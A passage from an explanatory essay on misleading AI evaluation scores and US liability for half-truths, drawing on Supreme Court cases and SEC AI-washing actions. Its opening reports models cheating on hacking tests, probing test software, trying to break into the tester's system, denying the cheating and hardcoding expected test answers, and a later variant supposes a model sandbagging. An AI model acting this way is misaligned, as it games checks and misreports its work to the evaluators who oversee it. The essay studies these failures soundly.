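A high score can also overstate the model's ability under the test's own conditions, because the model may have cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or were never meant to allow. Models looked up solutions on the internet, attacked computers that were not the target and probed the test software for answers. Every model examined tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and puts the rate of attempted cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 14.1%.

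These figures are for attempts, and AISI doesn't say that cheating inflated its own published scores. Its staff read transcripts by hand to prevent that, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating went undetected. The risk is greater for testers who only count flags. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a set of tasks without cheating, and cheats successfully in 14% of attempts, regardless of whether it could have solved the task. It would score about 40%. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that in the worst case cheating can make a result unusable.

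Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor way to find out. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which AISI attributes partly to differences in training.

Anthropic had found similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one hacking challenge, the model couldn't get its attack to work, so it searched the computer and found the flag in an ordinary file. An automatic grader would have recorded a success, although the model had not exploited the vulnerability. In a programming task, it made some code run seven times faster, then broke it with further changes. To pass the tests again, it wrote the expected answers directly into the program. A customer whose own tests could be passed the same way might pay for software that doesn't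 work.

Excluding every attempt that involved cheating can lead readers to underestimate how dangerous a model is. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's testing system. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. The correct score for that task is zero, yet a regulator would learn more about the model's hacking ability from the failed attempt than from the score. A pass rate that excludes cheating fairly measures performance on the assigned tasks, but the report should describe serious rule-breaking separately.

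### Why the same score can inform a regulator and mislead a buyer

Always testing the version and settings on sale, as the o3 and Llama 4 disputes might suggest, would often give the wrong answer about a dangerous capability. To measure what a capable attacker could achieve, AISI leaves internet access on during some hacking tests and has developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. It says openly that the public doesn't get models under these conditions.

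The same result would mislead a company that wanted to buy the model to check its own network. The product comes with its filters on, so it could do less than the report led the company to expect, even though the tester did what a danger test requires.

In Google's retest of GPT-4 Turbo, the score depended heavily on how the model was used. An attacker with a debugger and ten attempts could solve all of the buffer overflow tasks, so 1.00 was the right score for a regulator worried about that attacker. A security firm planning to build the same tools into a product, with one attempt per task, should have expected about 0.71. Someone who pasted the code into a single prompt and asked only for the answer would have got about 0.05. Meta's figure was a fair estimate for this last user, but not for a serious attacker or a likely customer.

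## When the law treats an omission as a misstatement

A reader who relied on a true but misleading score may want to hold the developer liable. Under US law, the outcome depends largely on whether the developer stayed silent about a subject or told part of the truth about it. Complete silence, called a pure omission, is usually lawful unless a rule required the developer to speak. A half-truth leaves out something readers need to understand what the developer did say, and courts can treat it as a misstatement. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not mentioning it to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them that he had dessert is a half-truth.

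A developer that publishes a score has made a statement, so disputes about evaluation reports will mostly concern half-truths. Liability depends on how important the missing fact was, where the statement appeared and, under most of the rules, what the developer knew.

### The common-law rule

In *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court discussed two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Under section 551, a party to a business deal who stays silent is liable only if it had a duty to take reasonable care to disclose the matter. Section 529 covers a statement that is true "so far as it goes" but that the speaker knows or believes to be materially misleading without further facts. The two sections overlap because making a partial statement can create a duty to disclose the rest.

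The Court gave two examples of half-truths. In a 1931 case, a seller of land mentioned two planned roads near the property but not a third that might cut through it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that by listing two roads, the seller had tacitly told the buyer there were no others that mattered. Grice's maxim of Quantity leads to the same inference. In the other example, a job applicant's résumé listed his previous jobs and then his retirement, but omitted that he had spent his retirement in prison for a $12 million bank fraud.

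The company in *Escobar* argued that a partial account is fraudulent only if it includes some of the unfavorable facts. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, quoting a comment in the Restatement that a wholly favorable account can be "as much a false representation as if all the facts stated were untrue". A developer therefore can't defend its report by arguing that it left out the unfavorable results entirely.

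English judges had applied the same principle in a criminal case, *R v Kylsant* (1931). Lord Kylsant was chairman of the Royal Mail Steam Packet Company, which published a prospectus in 1928 to raise a loan from the public. The prospectus correctly listed the dividends paid since 1911 and correctly stated that average earnings for the past ten years would have covered the interest on the new loan several times over. But the company had been making trading losses since 1921 and had kept up its dividends by drawing on money from the war years. A jury convicted Kylsant of publishing a statement he knew to be false, and the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the conviction. The judges accepted that the individual figures were true but held that the prospectus as a whole gave a false picture of the company's position.

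### Half-truths told to a government buyer

*Escobar* concerned bills for medical care. Universal Health Services owned a Massachusetts clinic that treated a teenager, Yarushka Rivera, under Medicaid, the public insurance program for poor and disabled people. A nurse whom the clinic presented as a psychiatrist prescribed her a drug without supervision, and she had a bad reaction to it. She later died of a seizure. According to her parents, only one of the five professionals who treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy, along with identification numbers for particular job titles.

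The parents sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for payment and triples the damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the bills, as the parents described them, were misleading half-truths. Anyone who read that a social worker had counseled a teenager would have assumed that the worker had the required qualifications. The clinic could be liable because it had made specific statements about its services without disclosing violations that made those statements misleading. The Court did not decide whether a bare request for payment implies that the supplier has obeyed every rule.

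The Court also called the standard of materiality "demanding". A missing fact must matter to the government's decision to pay, and the government can't make a trivial requirement material just by calling it a condition of payment. The Court rejected the government's argument that a health contractor could be liable for hiding its use of foreign staplers if the contract required American ones. But a supplier of guns that don't shoot could not escape liability just because the contract never said they had to. To be liable, a supplier must have known the truth, deliberately avoided learning it or recklessly disregarded it, but the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud.

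Suppose the developer in Variant B, which left out its 45% result, sells the model to a government agency. The contract requires the model to solve fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer's invoice describes the product as "evaluated at 12%". That specific statement about the product is misleading because it omits the 45% trial. If the agency learned of the trial and still paid in full, the developer would have strong evidence that the result was not material. A regulator that reviews the model without buying it couldn't use this Act, because nobody has asked it for payment.

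### What an investor has to prove

The main US rule against securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5. Part (b) prohibits false statements of material fact. It also prohibits leaving out material facts when "the statements made" would be misleading without them. *AI Claims and Disclosures* (Atleson, Walker and Forni, 2026), a presentation by lawyers at DLA Piper, lists what a claim requires. The misstatement or omission must be material, made with scienter (a guilty state of mind) and connected with buying or selling securities. Private investors must also show that they relied on the statement, that they lost money and that the misstatement caused the loss.

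*Macquarie* settled what counts as an omission under part (b). The company, Macquarie, owned terminals that stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. Two years later the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, argued that a separate SEC rule, Item 303, required companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their income, and that breaking this rule was enough for a fraud claim.

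The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Because the rule refers to "the statements made", an investor must first identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Staying silent is not a half-truth, even when the law requires disclosure, but the SEC can still take action against a company that violates Item 303.

A developer that tests a model's hacking ability and publishes nothing about it has made a pure omission. Once it publishes "12 of 100", it has made a statement, but it is less clear what else it must then disclose. It would probably not have to publish its results on biological weapons, but a second trial on the same hacking tasks is much more closely related to the score. *Macquarie* gives little help with such cases, because the Court declined to decide when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth. The Court also left open whether the other parts of Rule 10b-5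 cover pure omissions.

#### Materiality

An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court adopted this test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and extended it to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test* quotes a version in which the fact must have "significantly altered the 'total mix'" of available information. A fact that investors already know therefore adds little.

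Companies have tried to replace this test with a numerical threshold. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy that accounted for about 70% of the company's sales. Doctors had told Matrixx about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and one researcher had observed ten such cases. Matrixx forecast revenue growth of more than 50%, and later 80%, without disclosing these reports. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and therefore could not be material.

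The Court refused to adopt that threshold. Justice Sotomayor wrote that it would "artificially exclude" information that reasonable investors would consider significant, according to *High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument* (2011) on Jim Hamilton's blog. Courts must instead consider the source, content and context of the missing information. vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality* notes that statistical significance remains relevant but doesn't settle every case.

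After *Matrixx*, a developer could not dismiss a small internal trial as immaterial just because its result was not statistically significant. Suppose the model in Variant B had attempted only five tasks with the larger budget and solved two. A model with a true success rate of 12% would do at least that well about 11% of the time, so the result would not be significant by the usual 5% standard. Investors might still well want to know that the only trial with a realistic budget had produced a much higher score. The actual trial, with 9 successes in 20, is stronger evidence, since even the bottom of its margin of error is more than twice the published 12%.

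Materiality also depends on the reader. The 45% result plainly matters to a regulator, but investors would have to connect it to money. It might lead to restrictions on the model or lawsuits from victims of hacking, or it might be good news for a company that sells security tools. The connection is easy to make if the model earns most of the developer's revenue, as Zicam did for Matrixx. A court might find the same result immaterial to investors if it came from a minor research model.

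#### Scienter

Most courts accept an intent to deceive or recklessness as scienter, the required state of mind, but the Supreme Court noted in *Matrixx* that it had never decided whether recklessness is enough. Carelessness is not enough. At the start of a case, investors must allege facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter, which is difficult when all the evidence is inside the company.

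The Matrixx investors alleged that the company's head of research had discussed the complaints with a scientist, who sent him summaries of earlier studies linking zinc to loss of smell. When another researcher prepared to present his cases at a medical meeting, Matrixx wrote to him that he had no permission to use its name or its products' names. According to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*, the Court found a strong inference that the company had left the reports out intentionally or with deliberate recklessness.

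Two of the company's statements have close parallels in evaluation reports. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc., v. Siracusano* (2011), Matrixx declared that the safety of Zicam's active ingredient was well established, although it had run no studies to disprove the link with loss of smell. A developer makes a similar claim when it reports that a model lacks a capability without having tried hard to find it. Matrixx also warned investors in an SEC filing that product liability claims could harm its business, but didn't mention that two customers had already sued. A developer does something similar when it writes that a model "may" do better with a larger budget after seeing it do so.

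### Section 11 and innocent mistakes

A company that wants to sell securities to the public must normally first file a registration statement with the SEC. If that document contains a material misstatement, section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 allows people who bought the securities to sue the company. Like Rule 10b-5(b), section 11 covers lies and half-truths, but it also covers pure omissions of facts that the rules require in the document. Buyers don't have to prove scienter, so the company can be liable for an innocent mistake.

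The difference decided part of a case against Opendoor, a company that buys and resells homes. Opendoor had stated that its pricing algorithm could "dynamically adjust to leading market indicators". Former insiders said the algorithm was never accurate and that staff were told to ignore its prices. As Atleson and colleagues recount, the court found that the investors had not adequately alleged scienter, but let them proceed on this statement because it appeared in the company's IPO documents. The case later settled. Other SEC actions and investor suits over AI have been about simpler falsehoods.

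A benchmark score therefore carries more legal risk for a company when it appears in a registration statement than in a blog post. Section 11 usually doesn't cover system cards, but it does cover a score that the company copies from one into its registration statement.

| Rule | Who can use it | Is silence enough? | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud (Restatement, section 529) | Someone who relied on the statement | Only with a duty to disclose | Knows or believes that the statement misleads |
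| False Claims Act | The government, or a private person on its behalf | *Escobar* required a specific statement and left bare claims for payment undecided | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | The SEC, and investors who bought or sold | No | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness |
| Section 11 | Buyers of the registered securities | Only if the rules required the fact | None needed against the company |

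### When an honest opinion misleads

Developers often present their conclusions about danger as judgments, such as "We believe the model is below our danger threshold." The closest U.S. Supreme Court authority on such statements is *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a section 11 case.

Omnicare supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes and accepted rebates from drug manufacturers. In its registration statement, it said it believed its contracts with suppliers and others complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that the rebates were illegal kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought its shares then sued too. They alleged that one of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that one contract carried a "heightened risk" of liability, but they did not accuse anyone of dishonesty.

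Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion first asked whether the company had made a false statement of fact. A chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market has made a false statement if a competitor's resolution is higher, even if she didn't know about the competitor. If she says only that she believes this, and she does, her statement is true even if the belief is wrong. But a statement of opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion, and it can also contain a false factual claim. For example, the executive might say she believes her televisions are the best because the company uses a patented technology, when it doesn't use one.

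The second question was whether a sincere opinion can mislead through what it leaves out. The U.S. Supreme Court said it can, rejecting Omnicare's argument that an opinion informs readers only about the speaker's state of mind. The Court reasoned that readers of a formal document also draw conclusions about how the speaker formed the opinion. Investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" expect some meaningful legal inquiry, and they would have cause to complain if the company had never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers had advised the opposite. An opinion can therefore be misleading under section 11 if the company omits material facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion.

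The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test, which drew on a much older common-law idea. In an English case of 1884, Lord Justice Bowen wrote that when one side knows the facts better than the other and states an opinion, it implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. A developer that has the model, the transcripts and the unpublished trials knows the facts better than almost every reader of its report.

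#### Applying the test to a danger threshold

Suppose the developer's danger threshold is 40% of the 100 hacking tasks. The developer reports the 12% score and writes that it believes the model is below the threshold. If its staff privately think the model is above 40%, that statement of belief is false. If the developer adds "because it scored 12% in our most demanding test", it also makes a factual claim, which is false if the trial with 50 million tokens was more demanding.

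Suppose the staff sincerely believe the sentence. They know about the 45% result but think the model was lucky with the 20 tasks. They could be right, since the margin of error extends down to 26%. The omission would still probably make the opinion misleading under *Omnicare*. Readers would assume the opinion fairly reflected what the developer knew, but the developer's only test with a large budget had scored above the threshold. If the threshold were 90%, the same omission would matter much less, because even the top of the margin of error, 66%, is well below it.

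If nobody ran the larger test, the case depends on how much inquiry readers expect from a developer. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that investors take account of an industry's customs, so a developer could point to AISI's own cap of 2.5 million tokens, although AISI tells readers that this cap understates what models can do. An investor could answer that a developer who offers an opinion about danger should have tested with as many tokens as an attacker could afford, especially when the larger test would have cost about $1,000. That argument would have been weak in 2023, when models rarely gained much from extra tokens, but it has become stronger since AISI published its results on larger token budgets in 2026.

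The Court also considered how specific an opinion is. An executive who says she believes she has 1.3 million televisions in her warehouse implies that she checked more carefully than one who says she believes she has enough to meet demand. By the same reasoning, "we believe the model would solve fewer than 20% of these tasks at any budget under $10,000" implies much more testing than "we believe the model poses a low risk". A developer that gives a precise figure to sound rigorous may need more evidence to support it.

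#### The limits of the rule

The U.S. Supreme Court did not require companies to disclose every fact that contradicts an opinion. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has doubts, the company can omit the doubts, even if the junior lawyer turns out to be right. A developer could likewise leave out one evaluator's hunch that the model was dangerous if six colleagues with more experience had studied the results and disagreed.

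The comparison works less well for test results. Suppose six trials with large budgets produced scores of about 12% and a seventh, with a different scaffold, produced 45%. Six failures with other setups don't disprove the seventh result, and if the opinion is about what the model could do for a capable attacker, that result matters most. A developer who discounted it like the junior lawyer's view, or a court that only counted trials for and against, would miss its importance.

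Context can also keep an opinion from misleading investors, because they read it together with the surrounding hedges and disclaimers. Omnicare had warned that governments were concerned about rebates and might interpret the law differently. A developer could write next to its opinion, "We tested only with small budgets, and scores were still rising when the tests ended." Readers would then know how weak the basis for the opinion was. A general warning that evaluations are imperfect would be less informative, because it applies equally to a developer that has tested thoroughly.

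Investors also have to identify the missing facts, not just allege that the company lacked reasonable grounds for its opinion. They would need to learn about the hidden trial from a leak, a former employee or an official investigation before they had much of a claim. The rule therefore gives investors little protection against a developer that succeeds in keeping such facts secret.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact, but thought the majority had gone too far on omissions. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgment of how much investigation is enough, so an expert who honestly considered the inquiry adequate has not misled a listener who would have wanted more. He expected disappointed investors to attack wrong opinions by claiming they were inadequately investigated. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the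 Court should not have addressed omissions at all, because the lower courts had not considered the question.

Scalia's argument has some force for AI evaluations, because a plaintiff can always name an untried setup and claim that a reasonable developer would have used it. But under his approach, readers would have to rely on the developer's own standard for adequate testing without knowing what it was. A developer might sincerely think that one attempt with a small budget was enough, while readers imagined weeks of work. The majority's approach lets the developer solve the problem by describing what it did, which is much easier than testing every possible setup.

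*Omnicare* interprets section 11, and lawyers disagree about how well its reasoning fits fraud claims under Rule 10b-5. Bloomberg Law's *Omnicare's Square Peg Problem* discusses the difficulty of applying a test from a law that doesn't require scienter to one that does. Even where a court applies the test to a Rule 10b-5 claim, the investor must still prove scienter, so a developer that sincerely but carelessly gave a misleading opinion in a blog post would probably not be liable for securities fraud.

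### Verdicts on the five variants

The verdicts below are analysis, not settled law. None of the Supreme Court cases concerned an AI evaluation, and a court would pay close attention to the exact wording. The verdicts assume that the model can do much better than 12%, that this matters to investors, and that investors lost money as a result.

The developer originally concluded that the model "lacks advanced cyber capability". If that statement appeared in a registration statement and was false, the developer could be liable under section 11 in all five variants, because innocence is no defense. Its best argument would be that "advanced" is too vague to be true or false. For section 11, the table therefore covers the harder case, where the developer wrote "we believe" before the conclusion.

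| Variant | Liable under Rule 10b-5? | Liable under section 11 for a sincere "we believe"? |
|---|---|---|
| A: nobody tried a larger budget | Probably not | Perhaps |
| B: the developer hid the 45% result | Probably | Probably, if the belief was sincere despite the result |
| B: the developer overlooked the 45% result | Probably not | Probably |
| C: the cap is in an appendix | Probably not | Probably not |
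| D: the summary drops the cap | Probably not | Perhaps, if the filing contains only the summary |
| E: the model underperformed on purpose | No, unless the developer ignored clear warnings | Probably not |

In Variant A, the developer was at worst careless, which isn't scienter. That would change if its staff had seen most attempts run out of tokens while the model was still making progress and decided not to look further, which a court might call reckless. Under section 11, investors would argue that the opinion implied a more serious inquiry than one attempt with a small budget. They would have a fair chance if the filing didn't mention the cap, and a poor one if it explained how little testing the developer had done.

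Variant B is the clearest half-truth. The developer published one result and withheld a much higher one from the same set of tasks, like the seller of land who disclosed two roads but not the third. Hiding the trial on purpose would establish scienter. If the developer had forgotten the result, Rule 10b-5 would probably not apply, but section 11 still might, because investors expect an opinion to fit the information the company has.

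The developer has a better defense in Variant C because courts read a document as a whole. Investors who have the full report can find the cap in the appendix, and professional analysts can be expected to look for it. The defense would be weaker against lay readers, or if the main text contradicted the appendix, for instance by describing the test as an attempt to find the model's limit.

In Variant D, investors could find the cap in the complete public report, so its absence from a customer summary may not alter the total mix of information. Customers who received only the summary have a stronger claim under the common law. The developer can hardly deny knowing about the cap, because the full report disclosed it. But customers would have to show that they lost something by getting a more capable model than they expected. A company might be able to show this if it let the model run freely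 on its network because it thought the model couldn't hack. Consumer-protection law may offer an easier route, since it often requires no proof of intent.

In Variant E, the words "we believe" can matter a great deal. The flat conclusion is false whatever the developer knew, while the sincere opinion is only mistaken, and the developer omitted nothing it knew about the basis for that opinion. Investors could still argue that they expected checks for sandbagging, but only if such checks had become normal practice. If an employee had reported signs of sandbagging and managers had refused to investigate, the developer's conduct would be closer to recklessness.

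The developer may also have to act after publication. According to Atleson and colleagues, a company must correct a public statement that was inaccurate or misleading when the company made it. Courts disagree about whether the company must also update a statement that was accurate at the time but has since become misleading. In Variant E, the developer's conclusion was wrong from the start, so the developer should correct it if it later discovers the sandbagging. If someone invents a better scaffold a year later, the developer may have only a disputed duty to update.

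### The incentive to stay silent

These rules can seem to penalize the more open company. A developer that publishes nothing about hacking has made a pure omission, while one that publishes an incomplete result has made a statement investors can sue over. In *Matrixx*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that companies can limit what they have to disclose "by controlling what they say to the market", as quoted in the National Law Review. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to cut the hacking section from its system card.

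Legal scholars have made this criticism of securities law more generally. In *Disasters and Disclosures*, Langevoort (2019) examines lawsuits that follow corporate disasters and finds no clear duty to disclose known risks beforehand. Fraud law applies only once the company has said enough about that kind of risk, so cases become a matter of "wordplay". In *Making a Market for Corporate Disclosure*, Haeberle and Henderson argue that companies already share too little information and that fraud law discourages them from sharing more.

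Omnicare raised the same objection, warning that companies would stop giving opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that sellers have strong commercial reasons to talk about their products, and that it knew of no evidence that similar rules had silenced ordinary merchants. It added that discouraging misleading opinions would be "all to the good". A company can protect itself by explaining the basis for its opinion or making clear how tentative the opinion is.

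The reply is persuasive about sales claims. A developer that wants customers will publish its programming scores regardless of what its lawyers think, and it can add the budget and the number of attempts in one sentence. The rule also gives developers that do publish a reason to report more fully. In Variant B, the developer could remove the half-truth by adding the 45% result, but not by adding ten other favorable scores.

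For dangerous capabilities, the reply is much weaker. Few customers choose a model because it is bad at hacking, so publishing the test does little for a developer's sales. The developer may still want to reassure regulators and the public, and readers may become suspicious if a section from last year's report is missing. But these pressures are weakest for a developer with bad results, which has the most to lose by publishing them. A rule against half-truths can't force that developer to speak, which is one reason some governments have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report on dangerous capabilities.

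## SEC actions and investor suits over AI claims

The SEC and private investors have so far used these rules mainly against companies that exaggerated what their AI did, which lawyers call AI-washing. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's survey of SEC cases from mid-2026, describes only cases in which the SEC accused the defendant of claiming too much. None involves a developer that reported too low a score because it had tested a model badly.

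That is unsurprising, because overstated performance is what usually costs investors money. The cases are still relevant to evaluation reports because some depend on how a company got an impressive figure and what it left out.

### Claims with nothing behind them

The SEC's first two AI-washing cases, in March 2024, were against investment advisers. Delphia claimed its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia didn't have the AI capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and misrepresented its forecasts as AI-driven.

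In October 2024, the SEC (2024) settled a similar case against Rimar, whose owner had raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors for a business with a supposedly AI-driven trading platform. The SEC also charged Clifford Boro, a board member who had helped raise the money, alleging that he "should have known" about the misstatements. Lawyers highlighted this negligence charge in *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in “AI Washing” Scheme*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

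Kubient, an advertising technology company, went further and invented a test result. According to Quinn Emanuel, its share offering documents claimed that its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, which prosecutors described as an accounting fraud, and was sentenced to a year and a day.

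The SEC has continued to bring such cases. In May 2026, it sued a Texas cryptocurrency trader over a $12.3 million scheme that allegedly used fake AI trading bots (Bloomberg Law, *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says*, 2026).

These claims are outright falsehoods, or alleged to be, so judging them requires little analysis of how to measure AI. The SEC only has to show that the technology or the data didn't exist. The problem is harder when a developer ran a real test and reported the score correctly.

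### Nate and the 93% success rate

Nate's shopping app was supposed to complete purchases on other companies' websites. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by telling investors that AI did this without human help. The SEC (2025) alleges in an April complaint that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed virtually all of the early orders by hand.

In February 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger about the app's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". He replied that the automation alone succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, ignoring problems such as declined credit cards and assuming that Nate's users fairly represented the whole world. He put the rate above 99% for the customers Nate was targeting. The fund invested $4 million about five weeks later.

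The fund could not have learned from any of the conditions in the answer that people were placing the orders, even though the range and the conditions make the answer look like careful reporting. Saniger could argue that he was describing how the automation would perform under his assumptions, but that defense is weak because the employee had asked about the failure rate "today".

The same employee had also tried the app and seen a purchase go through. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors, so that workers could quickly complete any orders those people placed later. Buyers can't rely on their own tests if the seller can secretly help the product pass. Nikola, a maker of electric trucks, similarly released a promotional video in which a prototype appeared to drive along a road but was really rolling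 downhill. The company paid $125 million to settle the SEC's wider case.

In June 2021, the month Nate finished raising about $34 million more, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". If the SEC can prove its allegations, most of Saniger's claims were false. His answer about the success rate shows that a false claim can be so heavily qualified that it resembles an honest one.

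The Justice Department brought parallel criminal charges against Saniger. He pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first over AI disclosures to head toward trial instead of a settlement. The court in the criminal case set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for November 5. The SEC's civil case moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain. The court scheduled an initial conference in that case for June 26, 2026.

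### Presto's automation rate

The SEC case most similar to a missing token cap involves Presto Automation, which sold Presto Voice, a system for taking spoken orders at restaurant drive-throughs. Between 2022 and early 2023, Presto told investors that the system had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) that these rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the units that ran on Presto's own technology, off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, had to enter every order.

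Suppose customers place 100 orders. Workers abroad type in all of them, and restaurant staff step in on 5. Then 95% of the orders are completed without restaurant staff, even though humans helped with every one. A reader who sees only "95% non-intervention" will probably assume the AI handled nearly everything.

An automation rate depends on whose help counts as human intervention, much as a hacking score depends on the token budget. Presto reported its rate without saying whose help it counted. An analyst who covered its shares had understood the rate to account for any human intervention, and would have considered the truth material when rating the stock. The SEC cited this as evidence of materiality. A developer could likewise check whether a score is misleading by asking a few intended readers what they think it means.

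In October 2022, a Presto executive warned colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023, another executive objected that Presto was quoting figures above 95% to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto corrected the statements only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. It then disclosed that a newer version, in use at a few restaurants, still needed off-site workers for about 70% of orders. Even by Presto's own definition, the average non-intervention rate was 85% by December 2023, and only some restaurants reached 95%.

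Presto also left out that, until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on a system owned by another company, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology". The performance figures also came from Hi Auto, and Presto hadn't verified them. One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC considered that inadequate. The same problem could arise for the developer in Variant C, which put the token cap in an appendix, because a brief mention may not be enough if the rest of the document gives a different impression.

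The Presto case is only partly comparable to evaluation reports. Presto also falsely told investors that its product eliminated human order taking, so nobody can tell whether the SEC would have brought the case over the rates alone. Presto settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court decided whether the SEC was right.

#### Liability for carelessness

The SEC charged Presto under section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which prohibits obtaining money through material misstatements or half-truths when offering or selling securities. Negligence is enough, so the SEC didn't have to prove scienter. Private investors generally can't sue under this section.

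This adds a risk for the developer in Variant B that overlooked its 45% result. Rule 10b-5 probably doesn't apply to an honest oversight, but the SEC could use section 17(a)(2) if the developer raised money with the published score and should have found the other trial. A company with several teams testing a model could easily lose track of a result. The SEC also faulted Presto for having no established process for reviewing its filings, which left nobody formally responsible for their accuracy.

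| Case | Type of statement | Law the SEC used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Outright falsehood | Investment Advisers Act | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | Outright falsehood | Investment Advisers Act | $175,000 penalty |
| Rimar | Outright falsehood | Antifraud provisions, including section 17(a) | $310,000 in penalties |
| Presto | Half-truths and a falsehood | Section 17(a)(2) and reporting rules | Order to stop, no penalty |
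| Saniger (Nate) | Mostly alleged falsehoods | Section 17(a) and Rule 10b-5 | Contested |

When the SEC accepted a settlement with no penalty, it took into account Presto's poor finances, cooperation and corrections, so the lack of a penalty doesn't mean that the SEC thought the half-truths were harmless.

### Counting investor suits

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counted 7 AI-related securities class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Nearly all of that growth came in 2024, although the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which cites Cornerstone's figures, writes that such suits have "proliferated".

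Any such count depends on what "AI-related" includes. A broad definition could cover a suit over a chipmaker's sales forecasts, which doesn't concern what a model can do. A count limited to AI-washing would exclude that suit, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to include suits over driverless cars. The totals therefore don't reliably show how often investors sue over test results.

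### "Level 4" and "fully driverless"

*Shamoon v. General Motors* concerns the wording of claims about what an AI system can do. GM's subsidiary Cruise ran a driverless taxi service in San Francisco. In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled its entire fleet. GM shareholders sued, alleging that GM and Cruise had overstated what the cars could do.

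In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar decided which claims could proceed in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, and FindLaw reproduces her ruling. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the investors' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that anyone committed fraud.

| Claim about the cars | Did investors adequately allege it was false? | Could they proceed? |
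|---|---|---|
| "Fully driverless" | No | No |
| "The human out of the loop" | Yes | No, because they had not adequately alleged scienter |
| "Level 4" | Yes | Yes, against Cruise and two of its executives |
| "Safer than a human driver" | No | No |

The investors argued that "fully driverless" meant the cars needed no human input, when in fact remote workers often helped them. Kumar disagreed because GM had consistently explained that the phrase meant there was no safety driver in the car. Cruise and the press had also disclosed the use of remote operators, and California's regulations provided for them. Reasonable investors would therefore have understood the narrower meaning, which was true.

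Cruise was in a better position than Presto because investors could learn about the human help from many public sources. A developer could make the same defense if it regularly described its scores as "solved within 2.5 million tokens" and explained why the cap matters, but it would have more trouble if it had mentioned the cap only once.

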